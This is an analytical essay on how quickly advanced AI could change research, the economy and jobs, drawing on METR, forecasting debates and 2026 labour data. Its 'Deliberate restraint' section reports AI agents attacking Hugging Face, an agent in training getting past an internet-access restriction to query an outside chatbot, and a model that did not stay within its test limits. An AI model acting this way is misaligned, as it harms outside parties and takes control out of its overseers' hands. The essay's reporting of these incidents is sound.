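METR found no convincing evidence that shortages of computing power, experiments or data, or limits on algorithmic progress, would stop further gains within twelve months. This finding is the most relevant to the objection about chips and experiments, but it is also one of the less secure, because METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as new information came in. Anthropic's AI systems still mainly assisted human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

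A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, because a company could double its pace and then stop accelerating. For the loop to sustain itself, progress would have to keep speeding up without growth in staff or computing power, and METR was not observing a company under those conditions. Its findings are therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is still too weak, but they make it more plausible that the loop is getting stronger.

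Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the newsletter thezvi, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on bottlenecks, which matter most for what happens next.

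Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended the redactions, arguing that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

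There is also some reason to want outside checks on that analysis. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, "not yet by a factor of 2" gives readers a different impression from "about 2".

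In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey.

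The finding surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

### A century in a decade

The largest claims about speed are about technology in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

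Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution, grows about 25-fold a year. They get 25 by multiplying two yearly changes, a roughly tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of given ability and a roughly 2.5-fold increase in the computing power available to run models.

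At that rate, AI research effort would grow from 4 per cent of human effort to 25 times human effort in two years. The estimate leaves out any gain from AI researchers becoming cleverer as well as more numerous.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument allows for a considerable slowdown in the growth of effective computing power. They think the largest training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the supply of electricity, and they assume that software efficiency rises a further 1,000-fold. Together these would multiply effective computing power by ten million over a decade, or about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year when they wrote.

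They treat software, technology and industry as separate stages. In the software stage, AI improves AI, which needs little besides computers. A "technology explosion" would follow if AI also made rapid discoveries in other fields, many of which depend on laboratories and physical experiments. An "industrial explosion" would expand production, which also requires factories, machines and energy. Progress could stall after any of these stages.

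To show how disruptive such a pace would be, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925–2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. People would land on the Moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would last about seven months from its outbreak to the use of the bomb. Thirty countries would gain independence within a year, and the United Nations, the IMF, the World Bank and NATO would all be founded in less than eight months.

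In this version, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one they reached.

The danger in the thought experiment is that human thought, conversation and institutions would not keep up. If everything sped up equally, people would make the same decisions and history would just run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest imagining that technology advances at its usual pace from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that people would have much less time to notice and correct their mistakes, but they do not claim that fast progress is worse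 overall.

### From AI research to the rest of science

AI research is unusually easy to speed up with AI because a researcher can try an idea on a computer, get a score within hours or days and try again. METR's doubled pace applies to tasks of roughly this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could keep improving at the narrow skills that AI research rewards without improving as much at other valuable work. Anthropic's results are fairly good evidence that the software stage has begun, but much weaker evidence for a technology explosion.

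A shortage of research effort is unlikely to prevent a century of progress in a decade. At 4 per cent growth a year, total research effort increases about 50-fold over a century. To grow that much in a decade, it would have to increase by about 48 per cent a year, far less than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect once AI research effort matches that of humans.

Waiting is a more serious problem, because AI cannot speed up steps such as growing crops, following patients, building equipment and getting approval. If AI made nine tenths of the work in a field instantaneous and left the rest as slow as before, the field would advance ten times as fast, and a cleverer AI would not help further unless it could shorten the remaining tenth. A century of progress could therefore fit into a decade only if the steps that AI cannot speed up take no more than a tenth of the time that progress takes now.

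Mathematics may well meet that condition, since mathematicians need no laboratory. Medicine is much less likely to, because a trial that follows patients for five years cannot be sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. As an example of delay by an institution, they note that during the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

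Better AI might still shorten some of these waits. It could choose more promising drugs, so that fewer trials fail, or replace some experiments with simulations. Researchers could also run many experiments at once, if they had the money and equipment. How much time this would save is uncertain and probably varies widely by field.

The comparison with the war could hold even if the speed-up were less than tenfold. If technology advanced three times as fast as usual, ten years would produce roughly thirty years' worth of discoveries, although firms and governments might take much longer to put them to use.

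## How quickly would more capable AI change society?

A discovery changes little until people use it, so faster research would bring an upheaval within a decade only if diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to wide and productive use, were also fast. Steam power and electricity, the usual examples of general-purpose technologies, took decades to spread across the economy. People who expect slow change from AI think the obstacles that slowed these technologies will delay it too, while people who expect fast change think AI will get around most of them.

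### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those did, while people stay in control of it. They call this the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

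*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from research to social change into four stages. The table follows the slides Narayanan used to present the paper at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation, or turning methods into products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
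| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A company can release a better model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital or a court may need years to decide how to use it. The speed at which models improve is therefore a poor guide to how quickly society will change. GPT-4, a 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions.

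People wait for new software to prove reliable before they use it where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for purposes such as setting insurance premiums and assessing criminal defendants. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A newer tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in the developer's tests, but when hospitals tried it, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

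Slow adoption also slows invention, because developers learn from how their products fail. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares two AI systems to illustrate this. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each version on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so improving the system's design cannot remove them. For example, American air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious cost. If they are right, governments and employers will have time to see the effects of AI and respond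 before they become overwhelming.

### How electricity reached the factory

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. Productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

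Factories were slow to benefit from electric motors mostly because of their buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. Owners who bought an electric motor usually put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. They gained far more by putting a small motor on each machine. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this layout usually required a new factory, which made little sense to build while the old one was still usable.

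Many firms now use AI much as factory owners first used electricity, by adding it to an existing way of working. The comparison is convincing on this point but weaker on how easily firms can get the technology, because AI arrives over computers and networks they already own. Electrification is therefore better evidence that reorganisation takes a long time than that AI will be slow to arrive.

New technology has historically changed society more slowly than the war did, but not enormously more slowly. Electric motors went from supplying 5% of factory power to 50% in about twenty years, so AI would have to spread only twice as fast to make the same advance in a decade.

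A technology's early effects can also be the opposite of its later ones. Railways eventually replaced horses for long journeys, but at first they increased demand for horses, which were needed to carry goods between the station and the farm. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, the American agricultural census of 1860 noted the extraordinary growth in the number of horses. A few years of mild effects from AI would therefore be weak evidence about its eventual effects.

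### The work that AI can't do

Suppose a firm inspects buildings, and each inspection needs a site visit and a written report. Each visit costs the firm £50 and each report costs another £50, so £1,000 pays for ten inspections. If AI makes the reports free, the same £1,000 pays for twenty. The firm's output has doubled, but further improvements in AI writing will not raise it again, because every inspection still needs a visit.

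The same holds for a whole economy. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, and the rest can't be sped up or replaced, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − s). This limit is 2 when s is 50 per cent, 10 when it is 90 per cent, and 100 when it is 99 per cent, so nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

Output will less than double if the people who used to write reports can't do site visits, but it can more than double if drones can replace the visits or customers switch to services that don't need them.

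This calculation allows for a great deal of upheaval, though economists often use it to argue against expecting very fast growth. The bottleneck limits how much richer people become without limiting how many of them have to change what they do. Doubling output in ten years would take growth of about 7 per cent a year, several times what rich countries normally manage, and the economy would have to move half of its resources from tasks that had become free to those that had not. That is slightly more than the share of national income that the United States was spending on the war in 1944.

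#### Small gains or explosive growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.66 per cent over ten years. He started from research suggesting that about 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy were exposed to AI, and that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 per cent of those within the decade, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He estimated that AI would cut the cost of these tasks by about 14 per cent, and multiplied the two figures to get the productivity gain.

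Even if AI had done all of those tasks at no cost, the formula above would give a gain of only about 5 per cent. The estimate was low mainly because Acemoglu expected AI to take over few tasks. He based that expectation on systems available in 2023, which could not carry out long pieces of work on their own, so the figure is now mostly of historical interest. His method is still sound for small changes.

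*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examined whether AI could make the world economy grow by some 30 per cent a year, about ten times as fast as it does today. At present a growing economy can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers. Models of explosive growth assume that machines could do all the work, including research and building more machines. Extra output would then pay for more of these machines, which would produce still more output. Some of them would also improve the technology, so growth would keep accelerating.

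The two results differ because of the share of necessary work that only people can do. If that share stays large, each improvement in AI matters less than the last, but if it falls almost to zero, the labour supply no longer limits growth, though energy, land and raw materials still might. We can't tell from current evidence how small the share will become, because AI systems have so far made much more progress with work on computers than with physical work.

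### The case for fast change

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It disagreed with them most about recursive self-improvement, which it expected to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what AI can't do would no longer hold. It also objected that they had looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals spent a long time negotiating over sepsis software, but doctors simply started using ChatGPT. In one study, 76 per cent of doctors said they used it in clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Because AI can take instructions in ordinary language, people can start using it without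 a training course or their employer's permission.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such figures show deployment, not diffusion, because people who have access to a tool, or have tried it, don't necessarily rely on it for important work. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for jobs such as typing up dictated notes. In 2024 only 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, compared with 11 per cent the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT users gained access to reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of them used one on any given day.

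The surveys of doctors are hard to reconcile, probably because "using AI in clinical decisions" can mean many different things. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the headline figures exaggerate how much work has changed. But the AI Futures Project has good evidence that people can adopt AI without waiting for institutions, which removes one of the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity.

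The AI Futures Project also argues that only three groups need to adopt AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the American defence department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. If AI companies used their models to build vastly more capable ones, the project expects the new models to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

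This objection is strong where the danger comes from a few organisations. For example, a government could use AI in a war long before most offices had reorganised around it. The objection is much weaker for the whole economy, because there it depends on recursive self-improvement producing systems that can change laws and institutions quickly. Intelligence may help to persuade a parliament, but it may not be enough, since many clever people have tried to reform air traffic control and failed.

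The two sides also disagree about how much experience an AI system needs. The AI Futures Project argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the twenty years self-driving cars required can't be a natural limit. Future systems may well learn from far less data. But teenagers start with sixteen years' experience of the physical world. Faster learning also would not shorten a drug trial or a dispute over who should pay for an accident.

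#### What each side has changed its mind about

In April 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. One reason they gave for the change was faster progress on long programming tasks. They also estimated that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they aren't evidence against the argument that society will take decades to use it.

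Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their view of the economy, but in May 2026 they noted in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before causing harm, so slow diffusion offers little protection against misuse. They expect the danger from misuse to depend on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They also acknowledged growing evidence that teams of AI agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck, although they criticised Google for publishing too little about its demonstration for outsiders to check it.

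Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the whole thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. The agents of late 2026 come much closer to this than anything available when he said it, but his test is too loosely worded to establish whether they meet it.

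### The record of 2025 and 2026

AI has reached individuals quickly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its launch. But the number of users is a poor measure of economic effects. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people saved about a quarter of the time they spent working with it. At the same saving, people would have to use AI for 40 per cent of all working hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent.

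Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031. That would be much faster than electrification, but a firm that barely uses AI can still say yes, whereas a factory that drew half its power from electric motors had changed substantially. The survey figure also gives small firms the same weight as large ones.

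Spending on AI has grown much faster. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, multiplied by 3.2 in 2024 and by 4.7 in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Reuters (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios (2026) put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September. Both reports relied on unnamed sources.

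If both reports are right, the two companies' combined earnings equal about a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. The war was far larger, taking more than half of national income in several countries. But three more years of fourfold growth would bring the companies' earnings to about 7 per cent of world output, making AI one of the world's largest industries. Todd doubts that Anthropic's recent growth can last, partly because there are not enough chips.

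The shortage of chips limits how quickly AI can spread, though neither side discusses this much. Todd estimates that all the world's AI computing power could do the work of only about 100 million people with the abilities of GPT-5, a model from 2025. That is less than 3 per cent of the world's workforce. The cost of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but it rose by 30 per cent in four months as demand grew. More efficient models and new data centres will raise the limit, perhaps quickly, but for now there isn't enough computing power to replace most human work.

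Firms that pay for AI do not always profit from it. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenues above $1 billion were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Gains may have grown at the companies that already had some, and competition may have led firms to pass part of the benefit on to customers. Still, the flat share fits the view that buying AI is much easier than reorganising a company around it.

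Software should be one of the easiest industries to change, since programmers adopted AI early and their product needs no factory. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

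The bottleneck calculation gives a plausible explanation. If writing code made up a little over a third of the work, programmers who wrote it 2.8 times as fast and did everything else at the old speed would produce 30 per cent more releases. The rest of the work would include deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it. This is only an illustration, because more code is not the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may be of little use. AI agents are also starting to do more of the testing and fixing, so the bottleneck may not last.

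Overall, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy up to 2026. AI use has spread widely, but what firms produce has changed much less. The growth in AI revenue is the best evidence against their view, because companies seldom keep increasing their spending so quickly on something that does not help them.

### Deliberate restraint

People could also slow AI's effect on society by choosing to hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this restraint to come mainly from cautious users, and they recommend such caution. In 2026 several AI companies tried another kind of restraint by pausing part of their own work.

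After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after that run started. In September, an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused again, this time halting other training and tool use for its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in tests.

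In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

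On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

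The call did not stop new releases. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that estimate covers the whole year to October, so it can't show whether the company slowed down after Amodei's essay.

When one company pauses, the whole field is usually delayed by less than the length of the pause, because rivals keep working. Kapoor and Narayanan think competitors, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months. If every leading company stopped for three months, the next models would arrive about three months late, a small delay in a ten-year transition. A short pause can still be valuable if it gives engineers time to fix a dangerous fault, or banks and hospitals time to strengthen their defences. Slowing the transition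 itself would take an agreement that lasted years and covered both China and the United States.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker than that. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On the same day Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". None of the reported terms limits how fast the companies develop or release their models. An auditor's warning could delay a release only if the company chose to wait.

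## Could job losses or a financial crash bring upheaval on this scale?

The White House accord would not stop companies from replacing workers with AI as fast as the technology allows. For that to cause an upheaval as large as the war, AI would first have to take over many of the tasks people are paid for, and workers would have to lose jobs faster than new ones appeared. Household incomes and tax revenue would then have to fall so far that governments could not cope and political systems broke down. A crash in AI investment could also do great damage, even if AI replaced hardly any workers.

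### When wages rise and when they collapse

Automation has usually raised wages in the long run, although they stagnated for decades in early industrial Britain. Korinek and Suh worked out the conditions under which automation would stop raising wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) strictly, as the ability to do every task a person can.

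Their model breaks all work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, and only people can do the rest. As machines improve, the economy produces more, which raises wages by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. But displaced workers also crowd into those tasks, which lowers wages by making each worker's labor less valuable.

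Workers earn more than machines as long as labour is scarce. Labour stops being scarce when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where K is the quantity of machines and L the quantity of workers, both measured by how much work they can do. That share is 50 per cent if the quantities are equal and 91 per cent if there are ten times as many machines as workers. Beyond that point, some people have to do tasks that machines could do equally well, so they earn only what a machine would earn for the same work. In Korinek and Suh's ten-to-one example, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by about 85 per cent.

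Building more machines raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. The table shows the results of four simulations.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
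| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share within a few years, leaving a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

With the values used in the simulations, and if the supply of harder tasks never runs out, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines are taking over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse. The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern means that a period of rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

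The "bout of automation" scenario is the most relevant if AI masters office work long before physical work. In that scenario, wages would eventually recover, but several years of very low pay could do lasting political damage.

The model leaves out unemployment because everyone in it accepts whatever wage is offered. A single household also owns all the machines, so it gains from them what it loses in wages. Most real households own little capital and would be poorer if wages fell. Korinek and Suh add that a shortage of something nobody can produce, such as minerals, could eventually push wages down even under business as usual. But societies could keep up demand for workers by reserving some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people.

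### How many displaced workers can an economy absorb?

Employers often cut jobs before they cut pay, so mass displacement would probably show up first as unemployment. American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year and hire more than 60 million, counting some people more than once. A forecast of millions of lost jobs therefore doesn't necessarily imply a crisis. For example, Jacobs's *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers. That would be 10 to 12 million people, but if it took ten years it would add only about 5 per cent to ordinary layoffs. Jacobs also reports a far more serious warning from Amodei, who said in 2025 that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20 per cent within five years.

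During the Great Depression, American unemployment rose from about 3 per cent in 1929 to 25 per cent in 1933, an average increase of more than 5 percentage points a year.

The United States had to find work for people even faster after the Second World War. Its armed forces shrank from 12.1 million people in June 1945 to 3 million in June 1946 and 1.6 million in June 1947. This reduction of about 10.5 million people equalled 16 per cent of the labour force, including the military. The same share today would be 27 million people. Arms factories were also laying off workers, yet unemployment averaged just under 4 per cent in both 1946 and 1947.

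Suppose AI displaced 8 million American workers a year, or about 5 per cent of those with jobs, on top of normal turnover. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* gives the starting point, a labour force of 170.5 million with 6.9 million unemployed. If a fraction f of the people AI has put out of work find another job each year, the number still out of work at the end of the year is (1 − f) times the sum of the previous year's number and the 8 million newly displaced.

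| Share of displaced workers who find a job each year | Unemployment after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| 25% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| None | 8.7% | 18.1% | 27.5% |

The number of jobs AI destroys is the same in every row. If half of the displaced workers find new jobs each year, unemployment levels off below its 2009 peak of 10 per cent. It passes its 1933 level within five years only if almost none of the displaced workers find new jobs.

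Demobilised soldiers found work quickly for reasons that might not apply to people displaced by AI. No new machine could do the jobs they moved into. Households had saved heavily during the war and wanted cars, houses and appliances that factories had stopped making. Many veterans had a legal right to their old jobs, and the government offered them unemployment pay, cheap loans and free education. More than two million women left the labour force between 1945 and 1946, some by choice and others because employers dismissed them to make room for men. Demobilisation also ended, whereas AI would keep improving and could take over the jobs that displaced workers had retrained for. The episode shows that an economy can move a sixth of its workforce in two years if there is enough other work and the government helps, but AI might not leave enough other work.

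### The evidence of 2026

At the end of 2026 the American labour market showed no sign of mass displacement. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment was 4 per cent, its lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment had been 4.5 per cent a year earlier.

The unemployment rate can be low because people have given up looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by about a million in a year. However, ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* reports that the number of people who had stopped looking because they thought there were no jobs fell to 328,000 in November. Economists thought retirements and tighter immigration more likely explained the smaller labour force. The AI investment boom was also creating jobs in factories and construction. Among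 office industries, finance had lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, but employment in information and professional services changed little in November, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*.

Young workers may be doing worse. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, from firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the top two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the top group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15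 per cent lower in July 2025.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the pattern. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT.

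In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, and did not find an effect from AI. The rate was 7.3 per cent, between the 6.3 per cent of 2022 and the 7.8 per cent of 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It had not risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

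Both results could be correct. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café lowers employment in an occupation exposed to AI but isn't counted as unemployed. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually need a degree at 42 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. AI could therefore be pushing young people into worse jobs without leaving many of them out of work. Fairlie and Wu also warn that 2026 may have been the first year when enough firms used AI for an effect to show, so later graduates could fare worse.

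#### Remote work

Working from home could also explain the fall in junior hiring, because beginners who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn less from their colleagues. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI were largely those that people can do from home. High exposure to either AI or remote work, considered alone, predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

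The timing also fits this explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* found an "immediate" fall in early-career hiring after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Very few firms could have reorganised their work around AI so quickly, so this finding is weaker evidence for the AI explanation than it seems.

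Remote work can't easily account for everything, though. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even after controlling for it, and the gap kept growing in 2026, long after the pandemic's shift to remote work. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they do not rule out large effects from AI. Most likely, remote work started much of the decline and AI has since added to it, by an amount nobody has measured well.

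The effects are clearer in individual trades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on one online marketplace where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 per cent. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no discernible effect on total employment. So far AI may have changed who gets hired in some occupations, but it has not displaced workers at anywhere near the rate in the worked example.

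### From lost wages to lost taxes

In the Depression, governments collected less tax because the economy was producing less. Successful AI would increase production and create more income to tax, but a larger share of that income would go to the owners of AI systems and other capital. If a government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent, it loses $15 in revenue for each $100 that moves from wages to profits, just as more people need benefits. It could make up the loss by taxing profits more heavily.

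This would be much harder for a country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign-owned AI. In the Philippines, for instance, about 1.8 million people work in call centres and other outsourced office jobs. If foreign customers replaced them with American AI systems, most of the new profits would be in the United States, where the Philippine government could not easily tax them.

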